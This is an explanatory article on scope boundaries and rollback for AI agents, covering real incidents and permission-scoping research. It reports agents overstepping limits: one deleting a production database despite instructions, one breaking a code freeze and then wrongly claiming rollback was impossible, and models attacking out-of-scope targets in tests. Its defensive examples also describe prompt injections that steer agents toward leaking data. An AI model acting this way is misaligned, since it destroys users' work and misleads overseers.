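# Automatic rollback and scope boundaries for autonomous AI agents, and what they cost in lost value

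## What scope boundaries and rollback are

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools. It may edit files, run commands, query a database or send instructions to a company's servers, often with nobody watching each step. Operators use two controls to limit the damage from a wrong action. A scope boundary is an enforced limit on the resources, operations, amounts or time available to the agent. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state after the agent has changed it. Rollback is automatic when a rule, rather than a person, triggers it. Both controls can lose value, because a boundary sometimes blocks an action that would have helped and a rollback can discard good work along with bad.

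### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry), a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day, is the source of most of the public detail. The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

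To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request naming the operation (volumeDelete) and the volume. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, which the customers' businesses ran on, and the backups, so the deletion erased both. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

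Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full authority. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest scope available because the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which scope to pick. By both accounts, the token could do far more than manage domains. Even a token limited to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume, because the workspace and project limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it can perform.

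Crane wrote his post before the recovery, and later coverage often repeats its figures as if they were final. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, and that both men confirmed this. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* calls the restoration apparently complete. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months, which matches Crane's first post but contradicts what he and Railway said afterwards. Full recovery seems better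 supported because, although neither party is neutral, Crane had just contacted lawyers and had little reason to help Railway.

Despite the recovery, Crane describes about 30 hours of disruption, including a Saturday morning when rental customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of them. He spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

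In an earlier case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, but on 18 July 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, it deleted his database. The deletion wiped records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, by a count Tom's Hardware took from the agent's own messages. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, and a Replit spokesperson told IT Brew, for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that the platform's checkpoints (saved states) had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer. The Stack pointed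 out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. It also doubted that "production" was the right word for what looked like a quickly built test project, so the harm was probably smaller than the headlines implied.

Lemkin could therefore roll back, although the agent had told him he could not. Rollback was possible at PocketOS too, but only Railway's staff could do it, and by Crane's account they could not tell him for more than 30 hours whether it would work. An operator who wants to rely on rollback needs to know beforehand who can carry it out, and should not take the agent's word for it. The same caution applies to the "confession" that made the PocketOS story famous, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent generated that text afterwards, in reply to a question, so it is not a log of how the agent arrived at the deletion.

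In both cases, written instructions already forbade the action. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and Crane's agent had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked. Neither instruction was a scope boundary in the sense used here, because no mechanism enforced it. Crane himself calls system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives with every task, "advisory, not enforcing".

### The agent loop and where each control acts

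An agent works in a loop. It observes part of its environment (a file, an error message, the result of the last command), chooses an action, and carries it out, which changes the environment. Then it observes again. A scope boundary acts after the agent chooses an action but before the environment changes, and rollback acts after the change.

Let s be the state of the environment, which consists of the files, databases, settings and any saved copies. Let A be the set of all actions the agent could perform with the tools and credentials within its reach. An action includes its target, so deleting a staging volume and deleting a production volume are different members of A. The scope boundary defines a permitted subset A_S of A. When the agent proposes an action, the boundary checks whether it belongs to A_S. If it does, the action runs. If it does not, the boundary either refuses it, leaving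 s unchanged, or escalates it, which means sending the request to a person or another authority who may permit it.

Crane thought his agent was confined to staging. But the token in the unrelated file had added the deletion of a production volume to A, and no check removed it, so the action was in effect permitted. An operator's intended A_S doesn't restrict the agent until something enforces it. The token also determined the blast radius, the most damage that one wrong action or misused credential could cause. According to Abdelwahab, this token could reach everything in the account.

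For rollback, let s_before be the state just before an action and s_after the state just after it. An undo operator U reverses the action if

U(s_after) = s_before.

This condition is strict because U has only s_after to work from. Deleting any database leaves the same empty space, with no sign of which database was there. U can exist only if s_after still contains the missing information somewhere else. Suppose the state consists of live data d and a backup b, so that s_before = (d, b). Deleting only the live data leaves (empty, b), and U copies b back into place. Deleting a volume that holds both leaves (empty, empty), from which no U can recover s_before. Recovery was possible in Railway's case because the offsite copy acted as a third component that the deletion did not touch.

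The equation also holds only if the copy is current. Crane first restored PocketOS from the three-month-old backup, so the restored state lacked three months of bookings that were in s_before. Restoring even a perfect copy can discard good work that other people do between the mistake and the repair, and the longer the mistake goes unnoticed, the more of that work there is to lose. Replit's documentation, as quoted by The Stack, warned that a rollback discards all changes made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits.

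Some actions, such as sending an email, have no U. They are irreversible, meaning the operator has no way to undo their effects. Whether an action is irreversible depends on the tools the operator has, so it can change. Until the week of the PocketOS deletion, a volumeDelete request sent straight to Railway's servers took effect at once, while the same deletion made through the dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to both. The operation still exists, but a person can now undo a mistaken deletion if somebody notices it within 48 hours.

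Railway's change is a small example of how the two controls depend on each other. An operator with a dependable U for an action can leave that action inside A_S, so the agent gets more done. An operator without one has to forbid the action, require a person's approval or accept the risk. A rule that the agent may do only what somebody can undo would be safe in one respect, but it would shrink A_S severely because it would rule out actions such as sending a message to a customer or paying a supplier. The value lost would depend on how many of the useful actions cannot be undone.

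### Three kinds of rollback

"Rollback" can refer to at least three different operations, and a system that can perform one may be unable to perform the others.

Rolling back the agent's internal state returns its conversation, memory and plans to an earlier point. This helps when the agent has absorbed something false, such as an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page, and would otherwise keep acting on it. Rolling back a workflow returns a job to an earlier step and restores the files and records that later steps changed, along with the log of completed steps. Reversing an external effect means undoing something that has already reached a party outside the operator's systems, such as a payment or a published post. Often the operator can't restore the earlier state and can only use compensation, which is a new action that offsets the first, such as a refund.

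The distinction follows one in *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one session to the next. The survey separates an agent's memories from its task ledgers, and both from external commitments, which exist outside the agent's records but need to remain traceable to the records that authorised them. One of its examples is a partially completed purchase. Suppose the agent has paid and the operator then restores its memory, for an unrelated reason, to the point before the payment. The money is still gone, but the agent has no record of spending it and may well pay again. If the operator instead restores the files but not the memory, the agent proceeds as though the work removed by the restoration still existed.

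Products combine the kinds of rollback in different ways. A checkpoint on Replit now preserves project files, configuration, database contents, the conversation and the agent's memory of the project, so a single restoration covers the internal state and most of a workflow, but it cannot recall an email. The restore boundary separates what a checkpoint can bring back from the effects it cannot undo. PocketOS ran into this boundary during the hours when it was running on the old backup. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but they still existed at Stripe, the payment company, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. An executive at Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" feature for agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and anything else outside the customer's own organization are more difficult to undo.

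Research on rollback is thin, at least for agents with lasting memory. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that only 27, about 6 percent, included a way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what it cost.

Ding and colleagues call their counts scoping estimates, not a census. They counted literature rather than products, and their corpus includes surveys, benchmarks and some older cognitive science, where nobody would expect to find a rollback mechanism. The share with rollback among systems that could have had it is therefore presumably higher. The scarcity is still credible because most of their search rounds targeted work on governance and recovery, which should have overstated the share. That share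 rose from zero among the works they coded from 2023 to just under 10 percent among the latest.

### Where the two controls come from

Both controls predate AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program or person should hold only the permissions the task needs. A legal commentary on Mondaq calls the PocketOS token a textbook violation of this principle. Rollback comes from database research of the same decade, in which Jim Gray and others developed the transaction, a group of actions that the system accepts together (a commit) or undoes together (an abort). The usual example is a bank transfer, where the debit and the credit must either both happen or both be undone. The system typically locks the records involved until the transaction commits, which is tolerable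 for a fraction of a second but a serious problem if the job runs for hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a solution in *Sagas* (1987). They split the long job into short transactions T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which commits on its own, and paired each step that might need undoing with a compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order, from Cj back to C1. The drawback is that the equation above no longer has to hold. Cancelling a reservation frees the seat, but a traveller who found the flight full in the meantime may already have booked with another airline.

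## Deciding what an agent may touch

To confine an agent, an operator has to describe the permitted set of actions, A_S, precisely enough for software to check each action against it. The description usually starts with resources (which files, databases or servers) and operations (whether the agent may read, change, delete or administer them). Microsoft's guidance on agent identities recommends limits on both, as well as limits based on how sensitive the data is. An operator can also restrict an operation's argument values, such as how many rows one command may change. Other limits set how much money the agent may spend, how often it may act, how long its access lasts and who may receive its messages or payments.

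Suppose an agent has to fix a login bug in the staging copy of a booking application. A small policy might look like this:

```
default    deny
allow      read and edit files in the booking-app repository, branch fix-login
allow      run the test suite on the staging server
allow      read the staging database, at most 1,000 rows per query
allow      update the staging table "sessions", at most 50 rows per command
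allow      restart the staging web service, at most 3 times an hour
allow      post comments on ticket 212
escalate   any other action on a staging resource
limit      $5 of computing; all access expires after 60 minutes
```

This is a default-deny policy: it refuses any action that no other line covers. A request to delete the production volume, the action that brought down PocketOS, matches no other line and fails. A request to delete a staging volume goes to a person. Both outcomes assume that the agent can't obtain a stronger credential elsewhere, which is a matter of enforcement. The policy follows *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS advises operators to start from no permissions, add only what each task requires, restrict access by resource label and time window, and issue credentials that expire after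 15 to 60 minutes.

Some of these limits depend on what the agent has already done. If h is the history of its actions so far, an action a is permitted only if it matches an "allow" line and spent(h) + cost(a) ≤ $5. The permitted set A_S(h) therefore shrinks as the agent spends its allowance, and the system enforcing the boundary has to track the total spent.

The policy can also block the edit that would fix the bug, if the bug comes from a shared library outside the repository. The number of such false denials depends heavily on how the operator chose the scope.

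### Fixed roles, inferred scopes and escalation

A fixed role gives the agent one set of permissions for every task in a job. It usually errs by granting too much, because it has to cover the most demanding task and the agent keeps the same permissions for the least demanding one. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. With one common type of access token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools.

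Roles also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a "Reader" role and later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. AWS similarly warns of operators who grant broader permissions after an access error without checking whether the agent needs them, and never revoke them.

Software can instead infer an agent's scope from the description of each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared this with fixed roles on tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task needed some of 15 permissions, which Noyan weighted 3, 2 or 1 by risk, totaling 31 points. Limiting agents to their department's role removed permissions worth 27.9% of those points. Adding a small language model, trained to predict from a task's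 wording which permissions it needed, raised the figure to 84.4%. However, 23 of the 100 test tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed.

The typical error of inference is leaving out a permission the task needs. The 84.4% figure partly hides this, because the measure counts every removed permission as a gain, even a needed one. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a needed permission and reach a precision of 0.90, meaning that roughly nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks short, but it gave 42% of tasks a permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for the trained model at a similar setting. The exact rates come from invented tasks and a small test set, so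 they probably won't carry over to a real company, but the trade-off between missing and unneeded permissions seems likely to. An attacker who can plant text in the task description can also get the model to grant more permissions.

The remaining method is to start the agent with very little access and let it ask for more. The typical error with this method is that people approve requests out of habit. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that the approvals were mistaken. But a person who approves almost every request is a useful check only if the few they refuse are the ones that should be refused.

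Agents can choose tools with more privileges than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. An agent may escalate merely because a less privileged tool failed temporarily. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines two remedies: instructing agents to retry at the same privilege level before escalating, and giving them extra training to treat escalation as a last resort.

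Parkinson and colleagues propose charging agents for extra permissions. In their scheme, called elastic least privilege, an agent holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, up to a limit set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills gradually. The charge rises with the power of the permission (they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering) and with repeated requests. The agent receives the prices before it chooses a plan, so it can choose a cheaper one and return permissions it no longer needs. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether agents would plan around these prices, because nobody has yet tested the scheme.

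### How MiniScope finds the smallest sufficient set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) combines inference with escalation for agents that act on a person's accounts in services such as Gmail and Slack. It calculates the smallest set of permissions that an agent's plan requires and prompts the user to approve any that are missing.

MiniScope relies on OAuth, the standard that lets people give an application access to an account without handing over the password. Each service defines a list of OAuth permissions, and each permission covers certain methods, the individual requests a program can make. MiniScope arranges the permissions in a hierarchy, placing one below another if the methods it covers are a subset of the other's. Permission names don't reliably indicate this order. In Google Calendar, the permission to read events sits below the permission to read public events because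 the latter covers more methods.

When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan listing the methods it wants to call. Choosing the narrowest permission for each method separately can grant more access than necessary, because several permissions may cover the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Suppose a plan needs methods a and b. Permission P covers a and c, permission Q covers b and d, and permission R covers a, b and e. The narrowest choice for each method gives P and Q, which together allow four methods, while R alone covers the plan and allows only three.

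MiniScope therefore considers the whole plan at once. For each permission v, let x_v be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 if not, and let cost(v) be the number of methods it covers. The system then solves

minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v

subject to the condition that, for every method in the plan, at least one selected permission covers it. In the small example, P and Q cost 2 + 2 = 4 and R costs 3, so MiniScope selects R. This is an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the instances are small enough to solve quickly. If the user has already granted some permissions, MiniScope fixes their x_v at 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

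"Smallest" here means covering the fewest methods, not necessarily the least dangerous ones. A method that deletes mail counts the same as one that lists labels. An operator could instead use a measure that reflects harm, which Zhu and colleagues allow for, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Under MiniScope, an agent starts with no permissions. If a plan fits within what the user has already granted, MiniScope doesn't prompt the user. Otherwise it describes the missing permissions and offers four options: always allow, allow for this session, allow once, or don't allow. It also checks every call before passing it to the service. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent needed only read access to open the email, but its revised plan includes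 a deletion, so MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox. That request gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications and compared it with language models that chose the permissions themselves. Proprietary models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the optimal set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. The solver's own answer defined the optimum, so the size of the gap is more informative than the solver's win. On tasks spanning several applications, the worst model's choices allowed 2.19 times as many methods as the solver's.

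They also ran the solver on connectors, the links that ChatGPT and Claude offer to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when it needed only 32. Those permissions allowed it to modify and delete email, although the interface advertised only reading. This is perhaps the paper's most persuasive result, because it concerns products in use and doesn't depend on invented requests.

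The solver and the checks added 1–6% to running time. It is less clear how much MiniScope would bother people, because Zhu and colleagues simulated the users as well. Over three months of invented Gmail requests, the rate of confirmation prompts ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the simulated user's habits. A simulated security-conscious user got a quarter as many prompts from MiniScope as from a system that asked about each method separately.

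MiniScope's permissions don't restrict argument values. Once the user lets the agent send email, it can send any text to anybody. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer permissions can't solve this, because some of the right values don't exist when the user grants access. In their example, the agent must pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, and the correct amount is known only after Citi's server returns the balance. In their system, PAuth, each server uses the task to derive a formula for the call it should expect, here balance / 4. If the balance is $400, PAuth allows a payment of $100 to Citi but not one of $101, whereas a fixed limit of $500 would allow both.

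### Why the task does not settle the scope

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous. MiniScope avoids this assumption by working from the agent's plan, but it can only establish what the plan requires, so the user has to judge whether the plan is what they meant. In practice, tasks are often ambiguous. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to work out the limits from context. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for incomplete instructions, includes tasks whose access limits are open to interpretation and others that omit them. An operator can't fix the problem by classifying actions in advance as acceptable or excessive, because the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another (*SkillScope*, 2026).

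No method can always infer the exact scope from the wording of a request alone, because two users can type the same words and need different permissions. The method returns the same set of permissions for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. Granting every permission that either user needs gives at least one user's agent too much access, while granting only the permissions that both need gives at least one too little. Context, such as the project the user has open, will separate many of these cases, but the method is exact only if the context separates all of them. Asking the user can settle the rest, but it interrupts them.

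The scope may also change while the agent works. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another service for sharing code. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. While reading, the agent may discover that issue 745 depends on another issue, and a good summary might cover both. The user would probably agree to widen the scope, but the suggestion came from the page, where an attacker could plant a similar one. Clearing the agent's memory and working out a new scope for each request would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

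Ji and colleagues tested how agents act on instructions with gaps. They built 69 software-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or production system, while the environment and the correct action stayed the same. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did the right thing and nothing more fell from 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly to 8.6% when it was vaguest about the target. Vague wording about the action lowered this share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, apparently because an agent can often infer what was intended if it knows the target. The agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as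 when the system was contained (65.5%).

These agents ran small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, with confirmation prompts switched off, so stronger models may do better. But even a more capable model can't deduce the target if neither the instruction nor the surroundings identify it. An agent could instead ask a clarifying question, which Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 38–45% of runs, depending on the software around it, and DeepSeek-v4 did in 1.7%.

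### Permissions that combine

Even if each permission is justified, together they may allow more than anyone intended. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent collect information from one system and act on it in another. The best-known dangerous combination is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In an attack that Parkinson and colleagues cite, a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, using a token that allowed every step.

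A policy can forbid such a combination directly. In elastic least privilege, the price of a new permission includes a multiplier 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination the agent has already accumulated. For a combination of three properties, the multiplier is 1.5 after one and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third regardless of price. A property still counts after the agent gives up the permission, because what the agent has read stays in its working memory.

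Rules that forbid certain combinations of permissions can block legitimate tasks. Noyan tried rules that took away an agent's ability to make web requests if it could also read a database or an uploaded file. When applied to whole department roles, these rules blocked 57 legitimate tasks out of about 600, and 56 of the 57 never used both of the forbidden permissions. Checking which permissions the agent uses during the task would in principle avoid most of that loss, though Noyan did not test this.

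In an organisation with several agents, a dangerous combination may be spread across them, so that a review of each agent separately finds nothing. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for these cases before deployment. The theory places an organisation's resources in a tree, with the whole organisation at depth 0, its divisions below that, and individual resources at the ends of the branches. For two actions a and b on different resources, let D be the depth of the lowest branching point that contains both. The distance between them is

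d(a, b) = F · 2^−(2D+1),

where F is a number from 1 to 2 that reflects the more sensitive of the two resources. Actions in the same department are close together, and each level further up the tree at which their branches meet makes the tree part of the distance four times larger.

Parisel then draws a graph of influence between agents. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if their actions are far enough apart and either U can write to something that V reads or the two can communicate directly. For agents connected through a shared resource, the distance is the largest d between anything U can write and anything V can read, and it must reach a threshold θ that the operator chooses. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows.

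One of Parisel's examples has a finance agent and a release agent. The finance agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a queue of signing authorisations. The release agent can read that queue and a release manifest, which lists what goes into a new version of the software. An entry in the queue can unlock access to the manifest.

The finance agent's two actions both fall within the finance department, at depth 2, so the distance between them is 1.75 · 2^−5 ≈ 0.055. Wire transfers and the manifest meet one level higher, so the distance between them is 1.75 · 2^−3 ≈ 0.219. That equals the θ in the example, so there is an arrow from the finance agent to the release agent. The example limits each agent's span to 0.5, and both agents stay well under that limit even counting the actions they can reach through others. Yet the finance agent, which has no permissions in engineering, can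 authorise access that the release agent then uses. The theory has a separate test that flags this pair because approval authority coincides with a path of influence.

Parisel's theory is a design-time model, so a flagged pair is a configuration to review, not evidence that harm occurs or even that information passes between the agents. The model ignores time and the order of steps, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. The outcome also depends on where the operator sets θ. If θ were 0.22 instead of 0.21875, the arrow in the example would disappear and the test would no longer flag the pair, although the finance agent could still unlock the manifest. Parisel demonstrates the method only on an invented organisation, so it is not known how many of its warnings would be worth a reviewer's time.

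## Enforcing the boundary

Operators can place software that enforces a policy at several points between the model and whatever it changes. Different information is available at each point, so a later check may catch a mistake that an earlier one missed.

### One tool call from start to finish

Consider again the agent fixing a login bug in the staging copy of a booking application. It has edited some code and is about to run the tests. Suppose the test script starts by emptying a database table and, because of an old mistake, connects to the production database. Neither the agent nor the operator has detected the mistake.

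A language model produces only text. To run tests, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as `shell(command = "./run_tests.sh")`. The program around the model, often called the harness, carries out the request.

The harness also gives the model its list of tools, and that list is the earliest place to impose a limit. If the operator leaves out the shell, the model can't run a script. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, denying a whole tool removes it, while denying particular commands leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. Removing a tool is simple and reliable but crude, because it blocks every call, whatever its arguments. This agent needs the shell for its tests, so the operator has left it in.

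Next, a per-call check compares the tool's name and arguments with the policy. The policy allows the test suite, so the call passes. The check examines only the command's text, and "./run_tests.sh" contains no reference to production. Browser agents pose a similar difficulty, since one click may open a menu and another may place an order. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because those messages, unlike clicks, identify the operation.

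A sandbox can restrict the script while it runs. The operating system limits the program's access to files and the network, and the same limits apply to any programs it starts, however harmless the original command looked. If the sandbox permits connections only to the staging server, the script can't reach the production database and the test fails with an error. But a sandbox's rules are based on file paths and network addresses. Anthropic's version checks each connection's host name against a list and by default does not inspect encrypted contents. Checking host names does not distinguish the staging database from the production one if they share a name. Anthropic also warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data the agent can read.

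The script must also present a credential. One that works only on the staging database would stop the mistake even if the connection went through. The token in the PocketOS case allowed far more than its purpose required. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, with stronger rights only for as long as a workflow needs them. When several agents share a secret, investigators can't tell which one acted, and cutting off one agent becomes slow. Any program that can read a credential can also use it, so Claude Code can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real token. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic, inserts the real token only in requests to approved hosts. This keeps the token from leaking, but a command can still use all of the token's rights at those hosts.

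The database server is the last component that can block an operation. It receives the exact operation and has the table's current contents, so it could refuse to empty a table with 50,000 rows, or delay the deletion as Railway now does. But it has no record of the user's task or of what the agent has read elsewhere. Microsoft advises every service to recheck the caller's role and scope on each call, because a service that relies on an earlier check becomes the weakest point in the system.

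### Why an instruction is not a boundary

If the operator had instead written "never touch production" in the prompt, even a perfectly obedient agent would have broken the rule in this example, because it didn't know what the script would do.

More often the trouble is obedience itself. An instruction enters the model as text, along with error messages, web pages and emails, and the model computes its next output from all of them. The instruction can make a forbidden action much less likely, but the action stays available. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability

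1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

Attackers can also search for wordings that work, so the real odds may be worse. A deterministic rule produces the same result on every attempt, although a badly written one will repeat the same mistake. It is still worth telling an agent its limits, because it should then waste fewer steps on actions the boundary will block.

Reports from 2026 describe agents acting outside their authorised scope. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers switched off, completed an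 unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of fully simulated runs. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). All three reports concern testing, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. They do suggest that operators shouldn't rely on a model's restraint alone, even with the most capable systems.

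### A per-call check in full: Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on each tool call in enough detail to follow line by line. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, either allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum value or a text pattern. A rule can also specify a fallback for refused calls.

In their running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Partway through the job, the policy is:

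```
allow  search_emails    if sender = "alice@gmail.com"
                        and subject = "TODOs for the week"
allow  get_slack_info
allow  read_emails      if recent = 20
allow  send_slack_msg   if to = "alice"
```

One of the 20 recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent follows it, the agent calls the tool `send_email`. Progent puts every call through the same procedure:

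```
check(tool, arguments):
    for each forbid rule about this tool:
        if the arguments meet its conditions: return its fallback
    for each allow rule about this tool:
        if the arguments meet its conditions: run the call
    return the default fallback
```

No rule mentions `send_email`, so the procedure reaches its last line. The default fallback returns an error message to the agent with the reason for the refusal and a request to continue the task another way. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, so the user still gets the work they asked for. An operator can instead choose a fallback that asks the user or ends the run, but ending the run would also throw away the legitimate part of the task.

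The procedure contains no language model, so the same policy and the same call always produce the same decision. A language model does, however, draft the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted, and it proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the example, the first policy allowed only the search for Alice's email. After the agent read that email, the model proposed adding three tools. Once the agent had looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposed limiting messages to that name.

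Progent treats these two proposals differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, tests this by searching for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If such a call exists, the change is an expansion and requires approval from a person or under a preset rule. Adding the three tools was an expansion, but limiting the recipient was not. If the planted email tricked the model into proposing `send_email`, that would also be an expansion. The permitted set can therefore only shrink between approvals, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

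Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and many of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. The researchers report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which selected tools in advance without restricting their arguments, blocked more useful work and stopped fewer attacks than Progent.

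These headline figures come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, which was meant to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore contributed nothing to them. They result from the default refusal and the model's ability to write narrow policies, and the first policy, without any updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion lowered the rate slightly more than approving them all. Manual review brought it to 0%, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never approve actions such as payments to unrestricted recipients, so that result partly follows from the assumption. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, which suggests that a real reviewer would have few requests to consider, but it is unknown how well a busy reviewer would judge them.

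*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand and that the update step may loosen a policy after the agent reads planted text. The solver partly addresses the second problem by exposing any loosening, but somebody still has to refuse it. Another objection, which Shi and colleagues accept, is that Progent checks only tool calls. The example policy fixes who receives the Slack message but not its content, so a planted email could still distort the summary. Progent also cannot stop attacks that need no extra permissions, such as text that steers a travel agent toward one of several valid hotels. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests.

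### Giving the agent only a few operations

Progent filters calls that the agent composes freely from its tools. An operator can restrict the agent further by providing only operations whose effects are known in advance. *Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) applies this idea to agents that repair cloud applications. These applications consist of many small services that call one another, so restarting one can disrupt others. In records from Alibaba, a single restart affected a median of 8 services and as many as 177.

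The agent can propose only seven operations:

- restart a service
- drain traffic away from it
- restore the traffic
- cut off an unstable dependency
- limit the rate of requests
- change the number of running copies
- return a configuration to its previous version

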